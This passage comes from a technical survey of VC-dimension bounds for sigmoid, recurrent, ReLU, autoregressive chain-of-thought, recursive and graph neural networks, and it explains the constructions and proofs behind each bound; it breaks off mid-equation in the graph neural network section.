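$$z_1=w_1x,\quad v_1(1+e^{-z_1})=1,\quad z_2=w_2v_1,\quad v_2(1+e^{-z_2})=1,\quad w_3v_2=\epsilon.$$

Every equation is now a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the unknowns and the exponentials, and each exponential contains a single unknown. The weights determine all the extra unknowns, so the new system's solution set has the same number of components as the original system's.

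Each input needs its own copy of the extra unknowns, since the units have different outputs on different inputs. With at most $W$ inputs and $U$ units, there are at most $WU$ exponentials. Setting $q=WU$ in Khovanskii's bound gives $B$ a factor of $2^{WU(WU-1)/2}$, and the remaining factors are much smaller. The VC dimension is twice the logarithm of this, plus lower-order terms:

$$d = O(W^2U^2).$$

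Every unit has at least one parameter, so $U \le W$ and the bound is at most $O(W^4)$. Anthony and Bartlett state the bound with explicit constants as $d \le (WU)^2+11\,WU\log_2(18\,WU^2)$.

For the network with 784 inputs, 300 hidden units and one output unit, this bound is about $5\times10^{15}$, or 21 billion per weight. Counting the settings of 32-bit weights gave a bound of 7.5 million, so the sigmoid bound has no practical use for a network on a computer. It matters in theory because it shows that the VC dimension of a sigmoid network grows at most polynomially with its size even with unlimited precision, unlike that of networks that use $\Psi$.

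The bound implies that a single sigmoid architecture needs at least order $2^{n/4}$ weights to compute every Boolean function on $n$ inputs. Such an architecture must shatter the set of all $2^n$ inputs, so $W^4$ must be at least of order $2^n$. With Sontag's activation functions, two hidden units were enough. Before Karpinski and Macintyre's work, nobody could rule out that a sigmoid network of polynomial size could compute every Boolean function with suitable weights.

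The method extends to any activation functions from a Pfaffian chain. A chain of length $q$ multiplies the leading term by $q^2$, so the arctangent's bound is about four times the sigmoid's. Anthony and Bartlett also extend Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem on programs. If a program with $W$ parameters takes at most $t$ steps, of which at most $q$ calculate an exponential, then

$$d \le \big(W(q+1)\big)^2 + 11\,W(q+1)\big(t+\log_2(9W(q+1))\big).$$

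This result covers networks that mix sigmoid units with ReLUs, and radial basis function networks, whose units' outputs depend on the distance between the input and a centre. Only the exponentials count towards $q$, so a few sigmoid units in a large ReLU network add relatively little.

### A lower bound of order $W^2$

Sigmoid units can match threshold units on any finite set of inputs, because multiplying a unit's weights and threshold by a large number makes the sigmoid so steep that its outputs are nearly 0 or 1. A sigmoid network's VC dimension is therefore at least that of the threshold network with the same wiring. This gives a lower bound of 235,200 for the network with 300 hidden units. The largest VC dimension of a sigmoid network with $W$ weights is at least of order $W\log W$.

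Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, raised this lower bound to order $W^2$. They first built a network that combines threshold units with linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged. The result is surprising because a network of linear units alone has a VC dimension at most proportional to $W$, and a network of threshold units alone reaches only order $W\log W$.

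Each input is a pair of whole numbers $(x,y)$ between 1 and $n$, and the weights include $n$ stored numbers of $n$ binary digits each. The label is digit $x$ of stored number $y$. Threshold units compare $y$ with 2, 3 and so on up to $n$ to look up that number. A linear unit starts from the first stored number and adds the difference between each stored number and the one before it, up to position $y$. Pairs of threshold and linear units then extract the digits, as in the deep ReLU networks, and further threshold units select digit $x$. The network has $19n-13$ weights and shatters all $n^2$ pairs. With $n=1{,}000$, it shatters a million points using 18,987 weights.

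Sigmoid units can replace both kinds of unit. Large weights turn them into thresholds, and very small weights confine them to a stretch of the curve that is almost straight. Near zero the sigmoid is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{y}{4}$, so for small $\epsilon$

$$\frac{4}{\epsilon}\left(\sigma(\epsilon v)-\tfrac12\right)\approx v.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, the input $v=0.625$ comes out as 0.624998. The replacement at most doubles the number of weights, so about 38,000 weights are enough to shatter the million points. But each extraction step doubles the error, so to read 1,000 digits the first step must be accurate to about one part in $2^{1000}$.

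This argument requires only that the activation function approaches different limits on the left and right and has a nonzero slope at some point. Koiran and Sontag also show, without requiring the limits, that any function made of finitely many twice-differentiable pieces gives a VC dimension of at least order $W^2$, unless it is piecewise constant or a straight line, apart from possibly finitely many points. They also construct a network with order $2^{n/2}$ weights that can compute every Boolean function of $n$ inputs, while the upper bound implies that at least order $2^{n/4}$ are needed.

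The number of layers in their networks is proportional to $W$. For sigmoid networks with $L$ layers, Anthony and Bartlett give a lower bound of order $WL$ on the VC dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, the best known lower bound is of order $W\log W$.

### The gap between $W^2$ and $W^4$

Karpinski and Macintyre attribute the size of their upper bound to the factor $2^{q(q-1)/2}$ in Khovanskii's theorem. Khovanskii's proof removes the exponentials one at a time. Each removal introduces a new equation whose degree is roughly the sum of all the earlier degrees, so the degree doubles each time. When these degrees are multiplied, the exponents of 2 add up to $1+2+\cdots+(q-1) = q(q-1)/2$, which makes the logarithm of the bound quadratic in $q$.

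In simple cases this is far too pessimistic. Consider one equation with ten exponentials,

$$c+ay+b_1e^{\lambda_1y}+\cdots+b_{10}e^{\lambda_{10}y}=0.$$

We can show that this has at most 11 nondegenerate solutions by applying Rolle's theorem repeatedly. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function. Khovanskii's bound is $2^{55}$, or about $3.6\times10^{16}$. For networks with a single weight, Karpinski and Macintyre replaced the quadratic term in $U$ with a linear one, using a method that goes back to G. H. Hardy.

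In *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks* (1995), Karpinski and Macintyre wrote that they were working on a way to remove all the exponentials at once and expected to replace $(WU)^2$ with $WU$. Two years later they were more cautious and suspected that the factor $2^{q(q-1)/2}$ could be lowered to about $q^q$. The VC dimension would then be $O(WU\log(WU))$, close to the $\Theta(WU)$ rate for ReLU networks. In terms of weights alone, the bound would be $O(W^2\log W)$, which matches Koiran and Sontag's lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. For the network with 300 hidden units, the bound would fall from $5\times10^{15}$ to tens of billions.

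No one seems to have made this improvement yet. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) lists the known bounds for networks with one hidden layer, and those for sigmoid units with real inputs are still $O(W^2U^2)$ and $\Omega(W\log W)$. The true rate is plausibly near the lower bound, because the counting step is easily shown to be loose and no known construction exceeds order $W^2$. But a loose step in a proof doesn't show that the final bound is loose, and some network might still do better than bit extraction.

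### Inputs that are whole numbers

Much smaller bounds are available when the network has one hidden layer and its inputs are whole numbers of limited size, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. The exponential in a hidden unit then splits into powers:

$$e^{-(w_1x_1+\cdots+w_nx_n)} = \left(e^{-w_1}\right)^{x_1}\cdots\left(e^{-w_n}\right)^{x_n}.$$

If we treat $e^{-w_1},\ldots,e^{-w_n}$ as the parameters instead of the weights themselves, this is a polynomial. Each hidden unit becomes a ratio of polynomials, and multiplying by all the denominators, which are positive, leaves the sign of the output unchanged. The label therefore depends on the sign of a single polynomial in $W$ parameters, and Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem for formulas applies. Maass credits this approach to Bartlett and Williamson, who obtained a bound of order $W\log(WD)$ for inputs between $-D$ and $D$. (Anthony and Bartlett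 print a version without the number of hidden units in the logarithm, but their calculation of the degree leaves out the product of the denominators.)

In the network with 300 hidden units, each denominator has degree at most $784\times255+1$, and the whole polynomial has degree about 60 million. The degree enters only through its logarithm, so

$$d \le 2\times235{,}801\times\log_2(8e\times 6\times10^7) \approx 14.3\text{ million}.$$

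This is about twice the ReLU bound of 7.1 million, and 350 million times smaller than the bound for arbitrary real inputs. Dividing the pixel values by 255, as is common before training, doesn't change the bound, because the weights can be rescaled to compensate. The substitution doesn't work for a second hidden layer, because its inputs aren't whole numbers.

Huang and Li use a similar substitution for sine units, with the sines and cosines of the weights as parameters. They show that the Natarajan dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for more than two labels, is at most of order $W$ up to logarithms when the inputs have bounded size. It is infinite when the inputs are unbounded whole numbers, because they can then include the points $1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$. In their task, the network is told only how many times each number appears among $m$ numbers, and must give the remainder when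 their sum is divided by $p$. Two hidden sine units can do this exactly for any fixed $m$, while a ReLU network without constant terms needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ hidden units, which is 83 for $m=1{,}000$ and $p=10$. In their experiments, sine networks consistently generalised better than ReLU networks of the same size.

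## Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. Between elements it keeps a state, which consists of the outputs of its $U$ units, and it updates this state at every step with the same weights. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state when it arrives, the update equation is

$$s_{t+1} = \varphi(As_t + Bx_t).$$

The matrix $A$ contains the weights between units, $B$ contains the weights on the input, and $\varphi$ applies the activation function to each unit's weighted sum. After $T$ steps, the network takes a weighted sum of the final state and compares it with a threshold to produce a label. Koiran and Sontag (1998) proved the basic bounds for such networks in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*. In their setting, each $x_t$ is a single real number, and $W$ counts the adjustable entries of the initial state $s_0$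 as well as the weights.

The same weights work for sequences of any length, so one architecture defines a separate hypothesis class on sequences of $T$ numbers for each $T$. For most activation functions, the VC dimension of these classes grows without limit as $T$ grows, so each bound is for a fixed $T$. Koiran and Sontag were most interested in sequences much longer than the number of weights. A feedforward network that uses all its inputs can't have more inputs than weights, because each input needs at least one weight.

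### Unfolding in time

A recurrent network can be unfolded into a feedforward network by making $T$ copies of it and passing the state of each copy to the next. The unfolded network has $T$ layers and $TU$ units, and every weight appears in it up to $T$ times. It computes the same labels as the recurrent network, so any upper bound on the VC dimension of the unfolded network also holds for the recurrent one.

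For threshold units, Baum and Haussler's bound with $TW$ weights gives

$$d = O(TW\log(TW)).$$

This bound treats the $T$ copies of each weight as separately trainable. The other two bounds account for the sharing. Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem on programs bounds the VC dimension by the number of parameters times the running time. A recurrent network of piecewise polynomial units still has only $W$ parameters after unfolding, and each of its $T$ updates takes order $W$ arithmetic steps, so its VC dimension is $O(TW^2)$. Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem for sigmoid units also allows shared weights. Unfolding raises the number of units from $U$ to $TU$ but leaves $W$ unchanged, so their bound of order $W^2U^2$ becomes $O(T^2W^2U^2)$, which is at most $O(T^2W^4)$.

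Koiran and Sontag remark that bounds from unfolding look too conservative, since the layers all use the same weights. They were surprised by how large the lower bounds were despite this weight sharing.

### Threshold units

For threshold units, unfolding gives a loose bound when the sequences are long. The state is a list of $U$ zeros and ones, so it has at most $2^U$ possible values, and one can count the different update rules directly.

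Take $m$ sequences of length $T$. They contain at most $mT$ different numbers, so the network can encounter at most $2^U mT$ combinations of state and input. On these combinations, each unit is a linear classifier. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a unit with $w$ incoming weights can label them in at most about $(2^U mT)^w$ ways. Multiplying over all the units gives roughly $(2^U mT)^W$ different transition functions, meaning tables that list the next state for each combination. Two settings of the weights with the same table, initial state and output rule give every one of the $m$ sequences the same label, however many steps it takes. Shattering requires $2^m$ labelings, and taking logarithms gives

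$$d = O(WU + W\log(TW)).$$

A network with 100 units, all connected to each other, has about 10,000 weights. Ignoring constants, this bound is then 1.2 million for $T = 100$ and 1.3 million for $T$ = 1,000,000. The corresponding bounds from unfolding are 20 million and 330 billion.

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, there are only $2^{U+1}$ combinations of state and input, so the VC dimension is $O(WU)$ for every sequence length $T$. The same bound holds for inputs from any fixed finite set. Koiran and Sontag add a term $W\log W$, but it never dominates, because $U$ units have at most about $U^2$ connections.

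With real-valued inputs, the VC dimension of a threshold network can keep growing with the sequence length $T$. Koiran and Sontag divide the sequence into $k$ blocks of length $\ell$ and let the weights select one position in each block. The network outputs 1 if the sequence has a mark at any selected position. For each block and each binary digit, they construct a sequence whose marks all lie in that block, at the positions whose number has a 1 in that digit. The network's output is then that digit of the position selected in the block, so the network shatters $k\log_2\ell$ sequences. Since the network has no clock, each input also encodes its position, as $2t$ at an unmarked step $t$ and $2t+1$ at a marked one. The construction uses $8k+2$ weights. With $k = 100$ and $\ell$ = 1,024, a network with 802 weights shatters 1,000 sequences of length 102,402. In general, the lower bound is $\Omega(W\log(T/W))$,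 provided that $T$ is at least a constant times $W$.

This matches the upper bound only if $T$ is exponentially larger than $W$, and Koiran and Sontag asked what happens when $T$ is polynomial in $W$. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) answer much of this question with a construction in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*. They study a single threshold unit that reads the last $n$ bits of a string, appends its output to the string and repeats. The label is the last bit after $T$ steps. For every $T \ge n^2$, the VC dimension is at least $n^2/3024^2$, although a single step has VC dimension $n$.

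The $n$ weights store a table of labels, with each row encoded as a whole number. The unit recovers the binary digits of the selected row from the largest down, by testing whether the number minus the part already recovered is at least the next power of two. The difficulty is that one unit with fixed weights has to do everything: test, record the digit, move on to the next one and copy the rest. Doron-Arad and colleagues arrange the bits in blocks, spaced so that the weights for one job don't interfere with another. (The constant is tiny. The bound exceeds $n$ only when $n$ is above about 9.1 million.)

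This unit is easy to turn into a recurrent network. A chain of $n$ units, each copying the one before it, holds the last $n$ bits. The initial string enters as a sequence of $+1$s and $-1$s, followed by 0s, through a weight large enough to override the other inputs. The network has order $n$ units and order $n$ weights, so its VC dimension is of order $WU$, and the term $WU$ in the upper bound is necessary for some architectures. Together with Koiran and Sontag's bounds, this shows that the largest VC dimension of a recurrent threshold network with $W$ weights is $\Theta(W^2 + W\log T)$ whenever $T$ is at least of order $W^2$. The rate for shorter sequences remains open.

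### Polynomial and linear units

If the activation function is a single polynomial of degree $q \ge 2$, the final output is also a single polynomial in the parameters, so there are no regions to count. Its degree is below $2q^{T+1}$. The bound in Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem for formulas depends on the degree only through its logarithm, so the VC dimension is $O(TW)$. For linear units the degree is only $T+1$, and the bound falls to $O(W\log T)$.

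Dasgupta and Sontag, in *Sample Complexity for Learning Recurrent Perceptron Mappings*, had already studied the linear case. A linear recurrent network that starts from a zero state labels a sequence by the sign of a weighted sum of its $T$ elements. With $n$ units, these $T$ coefficients are not free: after the first $n$, each one is a fixed linear combination of the $n$ before it. So $2n$ numbers determine all of them. For $T = n+q$, Dasgupta and Sontag prove that

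$$n\left\lfloor\log_2\left\lfloor 1+\frac{q-1}{n}\right\rfloor\right\rfloor \;\le\; d \;\le\; 18n + 4n\log_2(q+1).$$

With $n = 10$ and $T = 1{,}010$, the VC dimension lies between 60 and 578. A linear classifier with 1,010 free coefficients and no threshold has VC dimension 1,010.

Their lower bound uses coefficients of the form $c_j = a_1^{j-1} + \cdots + a_n^{j-1}$, which satisfy such a recursion. The weighted sum is then $P(a_1) + \cdots + P(a_n)$, where $P$ is the polynomial whose coefficients are the elements of the sequence. Each $a_i$ takes its value from its own list of about $q/n$ numbers. A suitable sequence makes $P$ equal to $\pm1$ on one list, in any desired pattern, and 0 on all the others. The label is therefore one binary digit of $a_i$'s position in its list, and each of the $n$ lists contributes about $\log_2(q/n)$ digits. A network with order $n$ weights can implement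 these classifiers, so the upper bound $O(W\log T)$ is tight for long sequences.

### Reading one stored digit at each step

For sigmoid units, Koiran and Sontag prove a lower bound of $\Omega(WT)$. Their construction is a version of bit extraction that uses time steps in place of layers. A recurrent network can reuse the same weights for each digit it extracts, whereas a deep ReLU network needs new ones.

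The construction starts with a network that combines linear and threshold units. Its initial state holds $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, each with $T-2$ binary digits. At every step, a threshold unit and a linear unit extract the next digit of each number, as in the deep networks, so the $j$-th digit of every number is available after $j$ steps.

The inputs are sequences with a single nonzero element, a whole number from 1 to $k$. Its value specifies one of the stored numbers, and its position specifies a digit. If the stored numbers are 0.101 and 0.011 in binary, the sequence $(0, 2, 0)$ selects the second digit of the second number, which is 1. A few threshold units for each stored number detect when the input selects that number and its current digit is 1. The output unit then switches on and stays on. Two extra zeros at the end of the sequence give the signal time to reach the output unit.

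The network has $14k+2$ weights and shatters $k(T-2)$ sequences. With $k = 714$ and $T = 100$, it has 9,998 weights and shatters 69,972 sequences, or about seven per weight. The VC inequality is vacuous for this architecture unless there are at least about 187,000 training sequences. With $T = 1{,}000$, a network with the same number of weights shatters 712,572 sequences.

Sigmoid units can imitate both linear and threshold units on any finite set of inputs, so the lower bound carries over to them. For polynomial units, Koiran and Sontag replace the digit extractor with the logistic map

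$$x \mapsto 4x(1-x).$$

For every finite pattern of 0s and 1s, there is a starting value whose successive values lie below one half where the pattern has a 0 and above it where the pattern has a 1. For example, starting from 0.3 gives 0.3, 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02, which encode 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. This argument gives a lower bound of $\Omega(WT)$ on the VC dimension for any activation function with a continuous, nonzero second derivative somewhere, as long as $T$ is at least of order $\log W$. For polynomial units of fixed degree 2 or more, the VC dimension is therefore $\Theta(WT)$.

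### ReLU units

For recurrent networks with piecewise polynomial units, $W$ parameters and inputs of length $T$, Koiran and Sontag proved a lower bound of $\Omega(WT)$ and an upper bound of $O(TW^2)$ on the VC dimension. For ReLUs, the partition argument of Bartlett and colleagues nearly closes the gap between these bounds if we apply it to time steps instead of layers, with the same $W$ parameters at each step.

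Fix $m$ sequences. At the first step, the net input of each unit on each sequence is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the parameters, because it includes products of weights and adjustable initial states. There are $mU$ such polynomials. By Warren's lemma, in the form used for feedforward ReLU networks, they divide the parameter space into at most $2(4emU/W)^W$ regions. Inside a region, each unit stays on or stays off for each sequence, so the new state is again a polynomial in the parameters. The next update multiplies it by one more weight. At step $i$ the degree is therefore at most $i+1$, and each region splits again in the same way. Multiplying the counts for all $T$ steps and the output gives

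$$G(m) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{T+1} 2\left(\frac{2em(i+1)U}{W}\right)^{W}.$$

Comparing this with $2^m$ yields

$$d = O(WT\log(TU)).$$

Every parameter contributes to the bound once per time step, as if all the weights of a $T$-layer network were in its first layer. Sharing weights still lowers the bound, since the same method would give one of order $WT^2\log(TU)$ if the $TW$ weights of the unfolded network were independent.

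For 100 units, 10,000 parameters and $T = 100$, solving for $m$ with the constants included gives a bound of about 26 million. Koiran and Sontag's $TW^2$ is 10 billion before any constants.

The lower bound also holds for ReLU networks. The stored numbers never become negative, so ReLUs can double them and pass them on like linear units. Two ReLUs with net inputs $z/\varepsilon+1$ and $z/\varepsilon$ can replace a threshold unit with net input $z$. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 1 when $z \ge 0$ and 0 when $z \le -\varepsilon$. All numbers in the construction have finitely many digits, so some small $\varepsilon$ works for every sequence in the shattered set. The replacement increases the number of weights by only a constant factor. The largest VC dimension of a recurrent ReLU network therefore lies between order $WT$ and order $WT\log(TU)$. Reading several digits at each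 step, as Bartlett and colleagues do in deep networks, would plausibly raise the lower bound by part of the missing logarithmic factor.

When the activation function has curved pieces, the polynomial degree grows exponentially with time, and the same argument gives a bound of $O(WT^2 + WT\log(TU))$. This improves on $O(TW^2)$ only when $T$ is smaller than $W$, so most of Koiran and Sontag's gap remains for these units.

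### How far apart the bounds are

The table shows bounds on the largest VC dimension of a recurrent network with $W$ parameters. The last column ignores constants and uses $U \le W$.

| Activation function | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound for $W$ = 10,000 and $T$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $W\log(T/W)$, for $T$ above order $W$ | smaller of $TW\log(TW)$ and $W^2+W\log(TW)$ | $2\times10^7$ |
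| Polynomial, degree 2 or more | $WT$ | $WT$ | $10^6$ |
| ReLU | $WT$ | $WT\log(TW)$ | $2\times10^7$ |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | $WT$ | smaller of $TW^2$ and $WT^2+WT\log(TW)$ | $1.2\times10^8$ |
| Standard sigmoid | $WT$ | $T^2W^4$ | $10^{20}$ |

For sigmoids, the lower bound is $10^6$ and the upper bound is $10^{20}$. Koiran and Sontag suggested that reducing the $T^2$ in the upper bound to $T$ was a realistic goal, but *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* (2023) still cites the original bound. The square comes from the same step in Khovanskii's theorem that makes the feedforward bound so large. Karpinski and Macintyre hoped the feedforward bound could be improved to order $WU\log(WU)$. If it can, and the improved bound also allows shared weights, the recurrent bound becomes linear in $T$ up to a logarithm.

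The lower bound depends on very high precision. The stored numbers need about $T$ binary digits, and the early steps must be accurate to about one part in $2^T$. With $b$-bit parameters, the VC dimension is at most $bW$ for sequences of any length, as for feedforward networks. For 10,000 parameters of 32 bits, this limit is 320,000, so the network cannot shatter the 712,572 sequences given by the lower bound at $T$ = 1,000.

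Random noise has a similar effect. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* considers sigmoid networks with a small amount of noise in the output of every unit. Even very faint noise makes the later digits of a stored number unreadable. With noise, the sample complexity grows logarithmically with $T$ instead of linearly, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of one over the noise level.

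Researchers have also obtained bounds for particular kinds of recurrent model. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses Goldberg and Jerrum's approach to bound the pseudodimension in terms of $W$ and the maximum input length. The theorem on programs with exponentials in Anthony and Bartlett's book covers long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which use sigmoid gates to control what their memory cells keep. Each cell evaluates five exponentials per step, three for its gates and two for its tanh functions, so an LSTM with $U$ cells has VC dimension $O(W^2U^2T^2)$, the same order as an ordinary sigmoid network. There seems to be no sharper VC bound specific to LSTMs.

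State-space models alternate linear recurrent blocks with feedforward networks. A single linear block followed by a threshold belongs to Dasgupta and Sontag's class, so its VC dimension grows only with $\log T$. For deep models, Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, prove a generalisation bound that doesn't depend on $T$. It isn't a VC bound, and it requires stable linear blocks, in which the influence of an input fades over time. The bound shrinks as the blocks become more stable. Stability rules out the repeated doubling that the lower-bound construction uses to bring distant digits to the front.

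### Models that feed their output back in

A language model generates text by repeatedly applying one function that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), appending each token to the text before predicting another. The intermediate tokens can serve as steps of reasoning, known as a chain of thought. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such models can be learned when they generate $T$ tokens and the last token is the answer. Suppose that tokens are bits and that the class of functions that predict one token has VC dimension $D$. How large is the VC dimension of the class of functions that map prompts to answers?

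Joshi and colleagues show that the VC dimension of the class of maps from prompt to final answer is $O(TD)$, where $T$ is the number of binary tokens the model generates, the last being the answer, and $D$ is the VC dimension of the class of next-token predictors. From each of $m$ prompts, the model can pass through fewer than $2^T$ different strings before it produces the answer. Its answers to all the prompts therefore depend on its predictions for at most $m2^T$ strings, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most $(em2^T/D)^D$ ways to make these predictions. If the class shatters the $m$ prompts, this number must be at least $2^m$, so $m \le TD + D\log_2(em/D)$, which implies $m = O(TD)$.

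Some classes reach this rate, and Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) give an example with $D = 1$ in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. Each function in the class is defined by an infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of that sequence, the function outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. The class shatters the $T$ prompts that consist of one zero, two zeros and so on up to $T$ zeros. This is because, when a function's sequence starts with $T$ zeros, its answer to the prompt with $j$ zeros after $T$ steps is bit $T+j$ of the sequence, and these bits can have any values. Hanneke and colleagues also construct classes whose VC dimension grows like $\sqrt{T}$, $\log T$ or essentially any other natural rate between constant and linear.

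If the class of one-step functions is finite, feeding the output back in can't increase the number of functions. The VC dimension is therefore at most the logarithm of that number for any $T$, which again gives an upper bound of $bW$ for a model with $W$ weights of $b$ bits. For a threshold unit that reads the last $n$ bits, Joshi and colleagues count at most $2^{O(n^2)}$ functions, even with real weights, so the VC dimension is $O(n^2)$. Doron-Arad and colleagues' lower bound shows that this is the right order for $T \ge n^2$.

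These results are for learners that see only prompts and answers. Much less data is enough if the training data also include the intermediate tokens, because each example then provides $T$ correct one-step predictions. Joshi and colleagues showed that, at fixed accuracy, order $D\log T$ examples are enough for any learner that reproduces all the training chains. Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on $T$ but introduced a factor that can be exponential in $D$. Li then obtained the optimal rate in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), using a method that requires too much computation to run in practice.

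Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate with bagging. For binary tokens,

$$O\!\left(\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples are enough to reproduce the whole chain correctly with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on a new prompt. This is the same order as for predicting a single token. About $\log_2(2T/\delta)$ models vote on each token. For $T$ = 1,000 and 95% confidence, that means 16 models. A single model has to be right at every step, and Li showed that this can cost a factor of $\log T$. With a vote, it is enough that most of the models are right at each step, and different models can fail at different steps.

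For the threshold unit with an $n$-bit window, learning from answers alone takes order $n^2$ examples when $T \ge n^2$, compared with order $n$ when the data include the intermediate bits. The intermediate bits matter even more for computation, because they make finding suitable weights a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method exists without them.

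A bound free of $T$ in this sense can still depend on the length of the text through $D$. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with $L$ layers and a prompt of length $P$. They show that order $LW\log((P+T)W)$ examples are enough at fixed accuracy if the data include the chain of thought, and that some dependence on $\log(P+T)$ is unavoidable. The length of the text enters only through a logarithm because a transformer's depth doesn't increase with that length.

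All of these models choose each token deterministically, whereas language models usually sample it at random. Doron-Arad and colleagues replace the threshold unit with a logistic unit that outputs 1 with a probability given by the sigmoid of its weighted sum. They label each prompt by whether the final bit is more likely to be 1 than 0. For some very large $T$, the VC dimension of this class is at least exponential in $n$, compared with order $n^2$ for the deterministic unit. However, the final probabilities are very close to one half, so finding out which label the model assigns would take a great many samples.

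## Recursive networks and graph neural networks

Recursive networks process trees, such as the tree of operations in a logical formula, and graph neural networks process graphs, such as a molecule's atoms and the bonds joining them. Both apply the same small network, called a cell here, at every node, much as a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence.

### Recursive networks

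A recursive network works through a tree from the leaves to the root. Hammer and Jain, in *Neural methods for non-standard data*, define it for binary trees. If the root has label $a$, and the network has already computed states $s_l$ and $s_r$ for the left and right subtrees, then the state of the whole tree is

$$s = f(a, s_l, s_r),$$

where $f$ is the cell. A missing subtree has a fixed initial state, and a threshold on a weighted sum of the root's state gives the label. If no node has more than one child, the tree is a sequence and the network is an ordinary recurrent one.

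Take a cell with one linear unit and two weights, $s = a + w_1s_l + w_2s_r$, and let missing subtrees have state 0. Suppose the root has label 2. Its left child has label 3 and two children of its own, labelled 1 and 4, and its right child is a leaf labelled 5. The leaves have states 1, 4 and 5. The node labelled 3 has state $3 + w_1 + 4w_2$, and the root has state

$$2 + w_1(3 + w_1 + 4w_2) + 5w_2 \;=\; 2 + 3w_1 + 5w_2 + w_1^2 + 4w_1w_2.$$

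Unfolding this computation gives a feedforward network with five copies of the cell in three layers, but still only two weights. In general, the unfolded network has one copy of the cell per node of the tree and one layer per level.

The number of nodes $N$ and the number of levels $H$ affect the VC dimension differently. For ReLU cells with $U$ units, we can repeat the argument that cut up the weight space of a recurrent network step by step, going level by level instead. Extra nodes on a level add more polynomials, which only enter through a logarithm, while each extra level requires another round of cutting. The result is

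$$d = O(WH\log(NU)).$$

For a chain, $H = N$ and the bound is the same as for a recurrent network. A balanced binary tree with 1,023 nodes has ten levels, so its bound is about a hundred times smaller than the bound for a sequence of 1,023 elements.

### Trees of unlimited height

Barbara Hammer worked out much of the early theory of these networks, under the name of folding networks. In *On the Learnability of Recursive Data*, Hammer (1999) showed that their VC dimension is infinite when the trees can be arbitrarily tall, and that the bounds for recurrent networks carry over when the height is limited. The first result is unsurprising because sequences are trees, and the VC dimension of most recurrent networks grows without limit as the sequences get longer. *Recursive Networks* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 1999) reviewed results on the VC dimension of recursive networks of fixed size.

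An infinite VC dimension means no number of examples is enough for every distribution. Learning is still possible for any one distribution, because very tall trees must be rare. There is some height $H$ that trees exceed with probability at most $\varepsilon/2$. On the remaining trees the class has finite VC dimension, so finitely many examples are enough to get the error there below $\varepsilon/2$ as well (assuming some network in the class labels everything correctly).

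The number of examples this takes depends on how quickly tall trees become rare. Hammer's condition for the number to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ is that the probability of tall trees falls to zero fast enough as height increases. For example, suppose the VC dimension grows in proportion to $H$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If trees exceed height $H$ with probability $2^{-H}$, we need only consider heights up to 8. The limit rises to 200 if the probability is $1/H$, which is still manageable, and to $2^{200}$ if it is $1/\log_2 H$.

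Hammer, in *Learning with Recurrent Neural Networks*, constructed a learning problem that needs exponentially many examples, so the last case is not just an artefact of a loose bound. We can build a problem of this kind from the network by Koiran and Sontag that reads one digit of a stored number at each step. Let every input be a sequence that selects digit $j$ and ends as soon as the network has read it, so that the label is digit $j$ of the stored number. Digits at other positions don't help a learner predict this one. Let $j$ lie between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ with probability $1/(k(k+1))$, spread evenly over that range, so that $j$ is at least $2^k$ with probability $1/k$.

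After $m = 2^k$ examples the learner has seen hardly any of the positions beyond $2^k$, and it can only guess at those it hasn't seen. For some stored numbers its error is therefore at least about $1/(2\log_2 m)$. This bound is 0.05 after a thousand examples and 0.025 after a million, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes at least about $10^{15}$ examples.

In practice nobody knows the distribution of heights exactly. *Generalization ability of folding networks* (Hammer, 2001) gives two ways to obtain explicit bounds. One requires knowing in advance a limit on the probability of tall trees. The other uses the height of the tallest tree in the training data. If the tallest of $m$ training trees has height $H$, then with 95% confidence a new tree is taller with probability at most $3/m$, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 trees. The rest of the bound can then use the VC dimension for height $H$, as long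 as $\delta$ is divided among the possible heights, as in structural risk minimisation.

Another option is to restrict the network instead of the data. *On the Generalization Ability of Recurrent Networks* (Hammer, 2001) gives guarantees for recurrent networks whose update is a contraction, meaning that it always brings different states closer together. If each step at least halves the distance between states, the effect of an input shrinks by a factor of more than a thousand in ten steps, so the network's output on a long sequence depends almost entirely on the last few elements.

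### Graph neural networks

A graph can contain loops, so there may be no leaves to start from and no root to finish at. A graph neural network updates all the nodes at once, for several rounds. Each node $v$ has a state $h_v$, a list of $k$ numbers that initially describes the node (for example, which chemical element an atom is). In a common version, each round computes

$$h_v' = \varphi\Big(Ah_v + B\sum_{u} h_u + c\Big),$$

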